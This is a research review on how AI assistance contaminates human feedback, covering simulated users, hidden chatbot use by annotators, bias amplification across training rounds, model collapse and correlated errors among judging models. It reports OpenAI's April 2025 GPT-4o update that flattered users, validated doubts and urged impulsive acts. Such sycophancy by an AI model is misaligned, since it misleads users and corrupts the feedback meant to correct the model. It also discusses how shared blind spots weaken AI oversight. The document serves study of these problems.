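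Simulated users may also misrepresent when people trust an answer. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared models with people from an earlier experiment, who saw the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. When the wording was hesitant, people relied on the AI 6–15% of the time, depending on the subject. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini did so 66–93% of the time, while a small Qwen model never relied on any answer. In a separate test of larger models, the closest one differed from the human rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points. All these models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. But a collaborative model can't learn how its wording affects over-reliance from a simulated user that accepts or rejects nearly everything.

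Making simulated users more realistic is difficult. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings and tried it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some habits became more human, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Four models trained to imitate users or humanlike behavior also scored low, between 46.9 and 67.2.

That seems to conflict with the success of the fitted simulator in the study by Suh and colleagues. The tasks explain part of the conflict, because a simulated customer has to follow detailed private instructions, which small models trained on open-ended chat do poorly. A simulator can also resemble people in ways that don't make it more useful. Suh and colleagues found that some measures of resemblance, such as message length and when the user stops, roughly tracked how good the resulting assistant was, but others, such as capitalization, did not.

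### Which users do simulators represent worst?

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) examines whether simulated users represent some groups better than others. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria completed retail tasks with a GPT-4o agent, and the researchers compared the agent's success rates with real and simulated users. They averaged the gap over six levels of task difficulty.

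In the United States, the average gap was 11.7 percentage points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also completed a smaller share of tasks for the Black speakers (39.4%) than for the white speakers (50.6%). Among people aged 18–34, the gap was 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English, 15.6 for Kenyans, 17.6 for Nigerians, and 18.9 for both Indians and speakers of African American Vernacular English.

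Part of every gap comes from how the researchers defined difficulty, which was by how often the simulated user succeeded in five attempts. If it failed a task all five times partly through bad luck, the task will look easier when anyone else tries it. This doesn't explain the differences between groups, since all of them drew on the same 18 tasks. But most groups had only about 40 people, who did four tasks each, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

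The researchers also examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. Users caused 62% of the failures in the conversations with people, often by misunderstanding something or making an incomplete request, but only 40% in the simulated ones. A collaborative model should be able to prevent many such failures by asking a question or checking what the person meant, but practice with simulated users gives it fewer chances to learn how.

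## How does an assistant's influence enter data recorded as human feedback?

Real people can raise objections that simulated users rarely raise, but an AI may still have strongly influenced a judgment recorded as human. Feedback contamination is AI influence in data that developers record and use as independent human feedback. Unlike suggestions shown in a rating tool, some of this influence is unintended by developers and leaves no trace in the dataset, for example when annotators secretly use chatbots or users get used to an assistant.

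### Annotators who quietly use AI

Annotators paid by the task can earn more per hour if a chatbot does some of the work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West made an early estimate of how common this is. They repeated an earlier summarizing task on Amazon Mechanical Turk and, using keystroke records and a program that recognizes AI-written text, estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model.

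Newer figures vary widely by platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, using multiple-choice and written questions. They flagged people who both copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted at least once per written question, or who admitted using AI. In the standard version of the survey, these criteria flagged 8% of participants on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic researchers, and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. However, 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants came from closely related internet addresses, so some may not have been separate people.

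The suspected AI answers covered more themes than the others but were more similar to one another. When asked how drone operators should handle their data, 11% of the suspected AI users wanted it deleted, compared with 30% of the other participants. Including such answers in human feedback can therefore make a preference look less common than it is.

Simple countermeasures had mixed results. The researchers flagged no Prolific participants for using AI after asking them not to, but they had flagged only four of 50 without the request, so the difference could be chance. On Mechanical Turk, they blocked copying and pasting but estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI. There, 29% gave poor answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy.

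All these rates are uncertain because Xu and Malkin had no record of who had used AI. Their method can miss someone who gives a chatbot a screenshot and wrongly flag someone who drafts answers in a separate editor. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, conclude that nobody can yet reliably detect AI help in written crowdsourced answers. They surveyed 100 researchers who had collected such answers, 38 of them to train machine learning models. Forty-four had noticed AI use, and six of those kept the suspect answers without special treatment. Many treated unusually fast completion as a warning sign, but Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users were, if anything, slower than the others.

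### Does the same happen with ratings?

These estimates concern writing, whereas a reward model usually learns from comparisons or scores. A chatbot saves a lot of typing, but someone who only wants to finish a comparison quickly can click at random, which makes the learned reward noisier without reversing it. Xu and Malkin found that only 67% of suspected AI users passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 91% of the others, even though leading chatbots answered it correctly. They suspect that some people used AI for the written questions and clicked carelessly through the rest.

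Raters have more reason to ask a chatbot for help when they have to compare two long drafts and explain their choice in writing. Some people paid to produce training data for AI models have anonymously admitted using AI to do it, but we can't tell from their accounts how common this is.

AI use is also harder to detect when workers choose an answer instead of writing one. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) note that detectors built for text are unsuitable for multiple-choice labels, and instead measure how far workers' answers agree after accounting for a language model's labels. Suppose a model labels 100 replies as helpful and is wrong about 20 of them. Careful workers will reject many of the same 20, so their answers will agree beyond what the model's labels explain. Workers who copied the model will accept all 100,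 and if they change a few answers at random to hide the copying, their changes won't match one another's.

This approach can't distinguish a worker who copied the model from one who independently made the same mistake. That may matter little for training, since neither worker supplies information that the model lacks.

Even a minority of hidden AI users could change a reward. Suppose unassisted raters prefer an essay with a counterargument 60% of the time, and a share *c* of raters secretly submit the choice of a chatbot that always prefers the smoother essay without one. The share of correct choices becomes

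$$p = 0.6\,(1 - c)$$

If *c* is 8%, *p* falls to 55%, and the reward for including the counterargument drops by about half, from 0.41 to 0.21. If *c* is 33%, *p* falls to 40% and the reward becomes negative. These values of *c* come from a survey and a summarizing task, so they illustrate how large the effect could be and don't estimate how contaminated real preference data is. The studies provide evidence about the data, but the effect on a model trained with it is an inference.

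### When approval rewards agreement

An ordinary user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down records how a single reply struck them at that moment. A writer using an editing assistant for an essay about free buses may rate a polished draft above a question about who will pay for the lost fares, because the draft looks finished, while the question exposes a gap in the argument and creates more work. The benefit of the question may only appear when a skeptical reader sees the essay, long after the writer has rated the reply. Even sincere ratings can therefore favor agreement and smoothness over useful objections.

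OpenAI had a version of this problem in April 2025. It released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it had made the model too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had seemed beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

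A simplified example shows how changes that seem harmless can combine in this way. Let *w* be the weight on user approval and 1 − *w* the weight on the main signal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agreeable reply scores 0.4 lower than a candid one on the main signal but 0.6 higher on user approval. Its overall advantage is

$$-0.4\,(1 - w) + 0.6\,w = w - 0.4$$

With a weight of 0.3 on user approval, the candid reply scores 0.1 higher than the agreeable one. Another change that shifts the margin by 0.15 toward the agreeable reply would by itself leave the candid reply ahead by 0.25. With both changes, the agreeable reply scores 0.05 higher, and training makes agreement more common.

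OpenAI's testing didn't stop the release, partly because it relied on similar evidence. The company gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by measures such as their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their preferences between replies and how much they used it. But if approval favors agreeable replies during training, it can favor them in testing too. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results from users, a decision it later called wrong.

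OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That could help when users eventually discover that a reply misled them, but not if they never find out.

This episode provides evidence about a trained model as well as the data. It shows that a developer can train and test a model using users' approval, release it, and soon have to withdraw it. But OpenAI changed several things at once, and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It would have to compare otherwise identical models trained with and without the clicks to isolate their effect. The episode also doesn't show an assistant passing its blind spot to a successor through users, because people can enjoy agreement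 without having learned to from an AI.

### Does teamwork go as well as it feels?

Asking users about a whole project instead of one reply would capture benefits that take time to appear, but people can also misjudge how much an assistant helped overall. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided which tasks they could use AI on.

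The programmers predicted that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use it. At that rate, a task that would take 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it, and a programmer who believed in a 20% saving would assume that the task would otherwise have taken about 149. The programmers' overall impression was wrong even though the measured times came from their own records for each task.

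The slowdown itself is out of date as a guide to what AI can do. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for programmers from the original trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger because people tended to leave out the tasks they expected AI to help with most. Models have also improved since then. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours.

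It is less clear whether people have become better at judging how much AI helps them. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR knew of only one study that had both surveyed and measured the same people, the 2025 trial, so we can't tell whether the gap has narrowed.

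One possible cause of the gap is that AI makes work feel easier. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 836 people to do simple tasks, such as naming Olympic medalists, either alone or with a GPT-4o chatbot. Another 401 people predicted how long the tasks would take. Their predictions were accurate for people working alone but almost a minute too low for people using AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), which may use the same data, reports that tasks done with AI were predicted to take 43 seconds on average but took 86.

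In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, AI saved no time overall, though it saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks. It also lowered people's reported effort by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. Since the people who made the predictions were not the ones who did the tasks, the study doesn't show that anyone misjudged their own time afterwards, as the programmers did.

Less effort for the same result is a real benefit, and users can reasonably reward it. But if the developer treats their ratings as a measure of how good the result was, training on those ratings could discourage questions that make the writer think harder, such as the one about bus fares. This is an inference, because METR and Yu and colleagues studied beliefs about time and value, and did not use them as ratings to train a model.

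### Users who have adapted to an assistant

In METR's follow-up, between 30% and 50% of programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition, and another compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR thinks programmers were choosier mainly because they expected more from AI, though a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. An AI developer looking for raters who will work without AI may likewise end up with the people who like it least.

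Wanting to work with AI doesn't mean that someone's judgment has worsened. A writer might learn that an editing assistant is good with structure but never notices missing counterarguments, and start checking for them without its help. This improves the teamwork and makes the writer's feedback better informed. Another writer might stop thinking about counterarguments because the assistant never mentions them. Both may prefer a successor that works like the assistant they know, and the developer can't tell from their ratings which one has lost some independence.

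Even a better successor may get low ratings at first if people have to relearn how to use it. Training on those early ratings would make it more like its predecessor. The evidence that AI also changes people's taste in writing is indirect. Xu and Malkin cite a finding by Yakura and colleagues that people have become more likely to use words that language models use unusually often, such as "delve," but this doesn't establish that people rate chatbot-like prose more highly.

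*Co-Alignment* (Li and Song, 2025) argues that people and AI should adapt to each other. It criticizes RLHF for adapting the AI to people while treating people's ways of thinking as fixed. In its example, a chess grandmaster and a computer program play best when each learns from the other's strengths, not when the grandmaster blindly follows the program's moves.

In the main test, an AI had to cross a grid with obstacles but could see only the squares near it. Its partner could see the whole map and sent it short messages. The pair reached the goal 85.5% of the time when both could adapt, compared with 70.3% when only the AI could. However, the partner was a program standing in for a person. The version in which both adapted also had a component that guided the partner, so the partner's adaptation may not explain the whole improvement.

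Li and Song also limit how far each side can change. For the human side, training adds the penalty

$$\lambda_H \max\left(0,\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_H \,\|\, \pi_H^0) - \tau_H\right)$$

*D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far the partner's behavior, π<sub>*H*</sub>, has moved from its starting point, π<sub>*H*</sub><sup>0</sup>. The penalty is zero until the change exceeds the budget τ<sub>*H*</sub>, then rises at a rate set by λ<sub>*H*</sub>. This limits the amount of change but not the kind. Learning many useful commands could use up the budget, while no longer thinking about counterarguments might use very little of it. A developer also can't apply such a penalty to a real person's habits.

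A developer would need to know how good the finished work is to tell useful learning from lost independence. Suppose longtime users prefer a successor that resembles their old assistant. If readers who have never used either assistant also find the resulting essays better, the users have probably learned to work well with that style of help. If the essays are no better and newcomers don't share the preference, habit is a more likely explanation. Neither METR nor Li and Song asked people who had adapted to one assistant to rate its successor, so their work makes this bias plausible but doesn't demonstrate it in ratings or in a model trained on them.

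## Do small biases grow over repeated rounds?

A user's habits or an assistant's suggestions can bias one round of ratings, but that bias becomes an entrenched blind spot only if it survives several rounds. Over those rounds, it can grow, level off or fade. A model's outputs can also become less varied while their average quality stays the same, for example if every essay argues soundly but in the same way.

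Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, describe the loop with a function that maps a model's quality to the quality of the decisions people make with its help. If the next model reproduces those decisions perfectly, its quality equals the function's output, and the process repeats. Quality rises while people improve on the model's suggestions, falls while they make them worse, and stops changing when they do neither. A developer without an independent answer key can see that quality has stopped changing, but not whether it stopped at a good level.

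A simplified version for bias shows what separates growth from decay. Suppose raters have a bias *h* of their own, and an assistant with bias *b<sub>t</sub>* draws them a share *k* of the way from their own bias to the assistant's. Training then multiplies the bias in their ratings by *g*. The successor's bias is

$$b_{t+1} = g\left[(1-k)\,h + k\,b_t\right]$$

If raters with a bias of 2 percentage points move halfway toward an assistant with a bias of 10, their ratings have a bias of 6. If training copies the ratings exactly, the next three models have biases of 6, 4 and 3 points, approaching the raters' 2. If training multiplies the bias in the ratings by 1.5, the model's bias falls more slowly and settles at 6. If training multiplies it by 2.5, the next three models have biases of about 15, 21 and 29 points. The bias keeps growing only if *g* times *k* (the training multiplier times the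 fraction of the way raters move toward the assistant) is more than one, so training can amplify a bias in every round without the bias growing indefinitely.

### From people to an AI and back to people

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot showed each of 50 people 100 groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image classifier on these 5,000 judgments, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new groups.

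Another 50 people first did the task alone and showed no overall bias. They then did 300 trials in which they gave an initial answer, saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. They switched in about a third of the cases where the classifier disagreed. Their initial answers also shifted, from 51% "more sad" in the first block to 61% in the last.

Those first answers were unassisted, so the experiment provides direct evidence that contact with an AI can bias later unassisted judgments, at least within one session and on a simple visual task. Glickman and Sharot don't know how long the effect lasts.

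People who saw other people's answers instead of the classifier's did not become more biased. When the researchers swapped the labels, people who saw the classifier's answers but thought they came from a person answered "more sad" 55% of the time in the last block, and so did people who saw human answers but thought they came from an AI. The classifier's greater bias and the belief that its answers came from an AI both seem to have contributed to the increase in people's bias.

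The classifier amplified the bias because people's judgments were noisy, matching the correct answer only 63% of the time. When the faces are hard to tell apart, a classifier can match more of its training labels by leaning toward the more common one. The researchers tested this by training it on nearly perfect labels with a bias of 3 points, and its own bias was also 3 points. When they used random labels with the same bias, it chose "more sad" every time. An assistant that makes raters more consistent might therefore reduce the amplification in training, even as it influences the raters more.

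In terms of the formula, training multiplied the bias by about 5, from 3 points to 15, and people then moved about 0.4 of the way toward the classifier, averaged over all trials. The product is about 2, so another round could have increased the bias further. But the researchers didn't train a second classifier on the last group's judgments, and either number might have changed if they had.

Another of their experiments suggests that biases shrink over repeated rounds. People estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right, then saw the estimate of an algorithm that was about 25 points too high on average. After repeated practice with it, their own estimates shifted by only about 5 points. A successor algorithm that copied these estimates would lose most of the bias in one round. In a similar test, an accurate algorithm reduced people's average error by about 3.6 points. In the main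 version of the experiment, people thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were the same size.

Glickman and Sharot repeated several of these results with new participants, but no independent replication appears to have been published.

### Do people and models converge outside the laboratory?

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that biases compound across generations because biased outputs influence human decisions that later become training data. It cites hiring experiments in which people matched the racial preferences of a moderately biased model almost exactly. These experiments are strong evidence that biased outputs influence human decisions, but the claim that biases compound needs evidence from several rounds.

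*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) looked for evidence of a feedback loop in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The variety of ideas in users' messages dropped suddenly after new GPT versions were released and stayed lower, as we would expect from a feedback loop, but in some cases variety increased over time. A new version can also attract different users or encourage different tasks, so the timing alone doesn't show that users had absorbed the model's ideas.

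Evidence from forecasting counts against growing bias. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of language models with those of human forecasters across categories of questions. For the period before ChatGPT's release, the two error patterns had a correlation of 0.87, which suggests that the models had inherited human biases from their training data. After the release, the correlation fell to −0.28, although it should have stayed high or risen if people had started copying the models' errors. The kinds of questions may also have changed, so the drop doesn't rule out AI influence, but it is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which human and model errors become more alike.

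Groups that include people may also keep more variety. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which participants repeatedly revised stories. AI-only groups lost diversity, while groups mixing people and AI balanced creativity and diversity better.

### Models trained on model output

Researchers have run many more rounds without people by training each model on text or images produced by the previous one. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that, and so on. Later models predicted real text less well and sometimes produced text that the original model would never have written. They call this model collapse.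 When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

Collapse begins with the loss of rare material. Suppose one essay in 1,000 makes an unusual argument, and the next model learns from a sample of 1,000 essays. The chance that the sample contains no such essay is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%. If that happens, the argument may disappear for good. Random sampling leaves each argument's expected share unchanged, but arguments keep disappearing. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, observed a similar pattern with logic expressions, whose correctness they could check exactly. Over generations, the model's outputs remained correct but became less diverse. Adding fresh data slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

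In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue that replacing all the old data is unrealistic, because developers usually add new data to what they already have. They trained generations of small language models on children's stories. Error rose over the generations when generated stories replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when they were added to it.

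Their mathematical model explains the difference. With replacement, each generation adds the same amount of random error, so after *n* generations the total is *n* times the first model's error. With accumulation, the *i*-th batch is only one part in *i* of the data, and it adds only 1/*i*² as much squared error. The total is

$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

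The error never reaches 1.64 times its starting value, however many generations follow. But in practice, the error of a model that generated faces rose slowly even when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) adds that a model trained on accumulated data can still end up worse than one trained only on real data.

This protection works against random error, which differs from one generation to the next, but less well against an error that every new batch repeats. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) mixed unbiased real data with 50% biased synthetic data over several rounds, and the gap between the salaries the model predicted for men and women kept widening. In assisted rating, the equivalent of real data is a stock of unassisted judgments, which helps only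 with errors that the original raters noticed.

### When someone chooses what to keep

Assisted rating differs from these experiments because a person judges the outputs between rounds and can add information that the model lacks. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a closer case, in which a verifier accepts or rejects generated data before the next model trains on it. The paper proves for a simple statistical model that repeated selection moves the model toward whatever the verifier accepts as correct.

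Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11, and the first model's estimate is 7. If each round halves the distance to the verifier's estimate, the next models' estimates are 9, 10, 10.5 and 10.75. The error falls from 3 to zero in two rounds, then rises toward 1. A developer who stopped testing after two rounds would miss the later loss of accuracy. With a stricter verifier, the estimates would approach 11 faster but still converge to the same value.

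Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the synthetic digits that a verifier rated most realistic. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the generator improved greatly and nearly matched one trained directly on all of those images. With weaker verifiers, it stopped improving early or got worse. The verifiers were programs, so their standards stayed fixed, whereas an assistant can change a human rater's standards from one round to the next.

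*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models a loop in which users choose among generated samples, the next model trains on their choices, and users' preferences drift toward what the model produces. Without real data, whatever starts with a large enough advantage eventually takes over. In an experiment with ten kinds of images, simulated users who initially preferred airplanes raised the share of airplanes from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and cats took over when the users initially preferred cats.

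Consistently choosing one kind of image was enough to produce this outcome, and the drift in users' preferences was not the main cause. Preferences changed slowly in this experiment, and varying how fast they changed made little difference.

Real data prevented the takeover when it made up 90% of each round's training set. All ten kinds stayed near their original shares, whatever users preferred at first. Wei and colleagues also prove that enough real data leads to a single stable outcome. With the experiment's settings, however, the proof requires fewer than one synthetic example in ten billion, so only the experiment supports a 10% synthetic share.

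The choice of real data mattered as well as the amount. The researchers wanted each of four kinds of images to keep at least 8% of the output. Evenly spread real data failed to achieve this at half of the training set, but real data concentrated on the right kinds succeeded at only a third. This suggests that a developer with few unassisted judgments should collect them on the qualities most likely to disappear, if the developer knows which those are. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) proposes also preserving variety by alternating between conflicting preferences when selecting data.

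### Recommender systems

Recommender systems, which suggest things such as films and products, have had a similar loop for much longer than chatbots. They learn from clicks, but people can only click on what they see. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a research review, explains that this affects both training and testing. The system gets no feedback on items it didn't recommend, and test sets built from the same clicks leave those items out too. Studies going back to 2009 have found that such loops can make people's choices more alike and popular items more popular.

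In a simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), bias grew and then levelled off. The system began with unbiased estimates of users' interests, but each recommendation made a positive response 20% more likely, and each decision not to recommend made one 20% less likely. As the system retrained on these responses, its estimates moved away from users' real interests. They stabilized after about 10,000 steps, about 0.2 too high for one group of users and about 0.2 too low for another. The system had learned to predict responses it had partly caused, so a test based on those responses would not have exposed the error.

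The size of the final bias follows from the fixed 20% effect, which the researchers chose. Real users may get bored with repeated suggestions or look for things elsewhere, so a simulation like this can show how a stable bias arises but not how large it is on a real platform.

### Has anyone run the whole loop?

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on assisted ratings and then used it to assist the next raters. *ImageInWords* (2024) describes a practical version of this loop, in which annotators write detailed image descriptions starting from a model's drafts, and developers can retrain the model on the finished descriptions to improve the next drafts. The paper warns that annotators may rely too heavily on the drafts, and suggests comparing their work with descriptions written from scratch to judge the bias.

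*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports the closest experiment. Students labeled tweets according to whether they supported, opposed or merely mentioned government measures, or were unrelated to them. One group of seven worked without suggestions, and a second group of seven got suggestions from a model trained on 200 tweets labeled by experts. For a third group, the researchers also trained the model on each student's assisted labels from the first round, then used it to make suggestions to the same student in the second. This group had six students after the researchers excluded one who had accepted almost every suggestion within a second.

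The retrained models soon made different suggestions from the original model, but students didn't become more willing to accept them. The third group accepted 68% of suggestions in the first round and 69% in the second. Its accuracy on tweets with expert labels fell only slightly, from 84% to 82%, while students without suggestions scored 74% and 68%. The researchers found no general growth in bias, though individual students differed considerably.

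This is only weak evidence that the full loop is safe. It covered two rounds, and each successor assisted the person who had trained it instead of someone new. The accuracy check also used tweets from the original model's training set, so 94% of the suggestions the third group saw were right. In a separate test on tweets held back from training, the model was right only 68% of the time. The students probably saw many more wrong suggestions on the new tweets, but those tweets had no expert labels, so nobody could check whether the students caught the errors.

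Beck, Lee and colleagues also trained new models on each group's labels, a small version of the comparison that McAleese and colleagues had found too expensive. Models trained on assisted labels matched the experts' labels better than models trained on unassisted ones. The students seem to have picked up the experts' knowledge from the suggestions and passed it to the next model through their labels. But the test favored the assisted groups, because their suggestions came from a model trained on the same expert labels.

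Sühr and colleagues provide the best evidence that repeated assistance could improve judgment against an outside standard. They asked 1,408 people to solve puzzles that involve choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit, for which a computer can find the best solution. People working alone achieved 90.9% of the maximum value. With suggestions from a model that achieved 72%, they reached 89.4%, and with suggestions from one that achieved 92%, they reached 92.6%.

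If each successor copied the assisted solutions perfectly, even the weakest model would improve from 72% to about 89% in one round. Gains would then shrink until quality settled at around 92%, slightly above what people achieved alone. But the researchers inferred this path from separate groups rather than running the rounds in sequence. They trained all the models on optimal solutions, so the models had not inherited errors from earlier users. The puzzle also showed the total values of the person's and the model's solutions, which made it easy to see which was better. Even so, people sometimes submitted a worse solution than the model had suggested.

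## Does using a different model as the assistant help?

In the puzzle used by Sühr and colleagues, people could see which solution was worth more. People rating an essay or a conversation have no such score, so a developer might try to break the circular dependency by giving them an assistant from another company. This works only if the new assistant doesn't share the original's blind spots, but models from different companies can fail on the same items.

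### What independence means

Researchers often measure the overlap with φ (phi), the correlation between two judges' errors. If the judges are wrong on shares *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> of the items, and both are wrong on a share *p*<sub>12</sub>, then

$$\phi = \frac{p_{12} - p_1 p_2}{\sigma_1 \sigma_2}$$

Here σ<sub>1</sub> and σ<sub>2</sub> are the standard deviations of the two judges' errors, each equal to the square root of *p*(1 − *p*) for that judge. The correlation is zero when the errors are unrelated and one when both judges are wrong on exactly the same items. Suppose two models each judge whether 100 essays need another counterargument, and each misjudges 20 of them.

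| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 72 | 8 |
| First model wrong | 8 | 12 |

Both models are wrong on 12 essays, compared with 4 if their errors were unrelated, so φ is (0.12 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.5. The second model gets 8 of the 20 essays right that the first gets wrong, whereas a model with the same accuracy but unrelated errors would get 16 right.

A low φ is not enough, though. If φ were only 0.3 but the second model were wrong about 40 essays, the two models would share about 14 errors instead of 12. A coin toss would have a φ of zero with the first model. It would contradict 10 of the first model's 20 errors, more than the real second model does, but also 40 of its 80 correct answers.

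### How much do different models' errors overlap?

Shi and colleagues found a φ of 0.60 between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and of 0.41 between people and models. An ideal selector, which always picks the right answer when either source has it, would have scored 74.9% on their test items with the two models, and 78.1–79.1% with one model and a committee of three unassisted people. A person's judgment therefore added more than a second model's. Lucky guesses inflate both figures, because the selector keeps them all, and people may have guessed more often than the models.

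People sometimes have less to add. In a test where GPT-5-mini was much more accurate overall, Xu and colleagues found that human majorities were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items.

The gap between people and models is larger in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. The human range comes from earlier research on other questions, so the comparison is rough.

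Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average φ between them was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

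If the average correlation stayed the same, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas nine independent judges with similar accuracy would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two other datasets, the best model beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

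By the same measure, human raters were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. This comparison favors people because the answer key was the majority view of 100 human annotators, so an error that most people share would count as correct.

A developer who knows only the average φ will probably underestimate how often every available assistant misses the same thing, which is the most serious case. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models and found that all of them failed on 16 of 480 questions in one set and 6 of 200 in another. These rates were far higher than a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted, even with only one model per provider. The counts are small, so the size of the discrepancy is uncertain.

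### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both miss a question choose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers and similar sizes.

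Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, in a study of 130 models. Their measure of similarity subtracts the agreement that the models' accuracy alone would produce, and they compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers.

Better models can share fewer errors in total even when their errors are more correlated, because they make fewer errors overall. Suppose two models that are each wrong 30% of the time, with a φ of 0.4, are replaced by two that are each wrong 10% of the time, with a φ of 0.6. The share of items that both get wrong falls from 17.4% to 6.4%. But the second model is now right on only 36% of the items the first gets wrong, down from 42%, so comparing their answers is less likely to expose each remaining error.

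The 2026 studies show that newer models still share many errors. The studies used different tasks, so comparing Kohli's 0.39 with the 0.60 found by Shi and colleagues doesn't show whether the correlation has kept rising.

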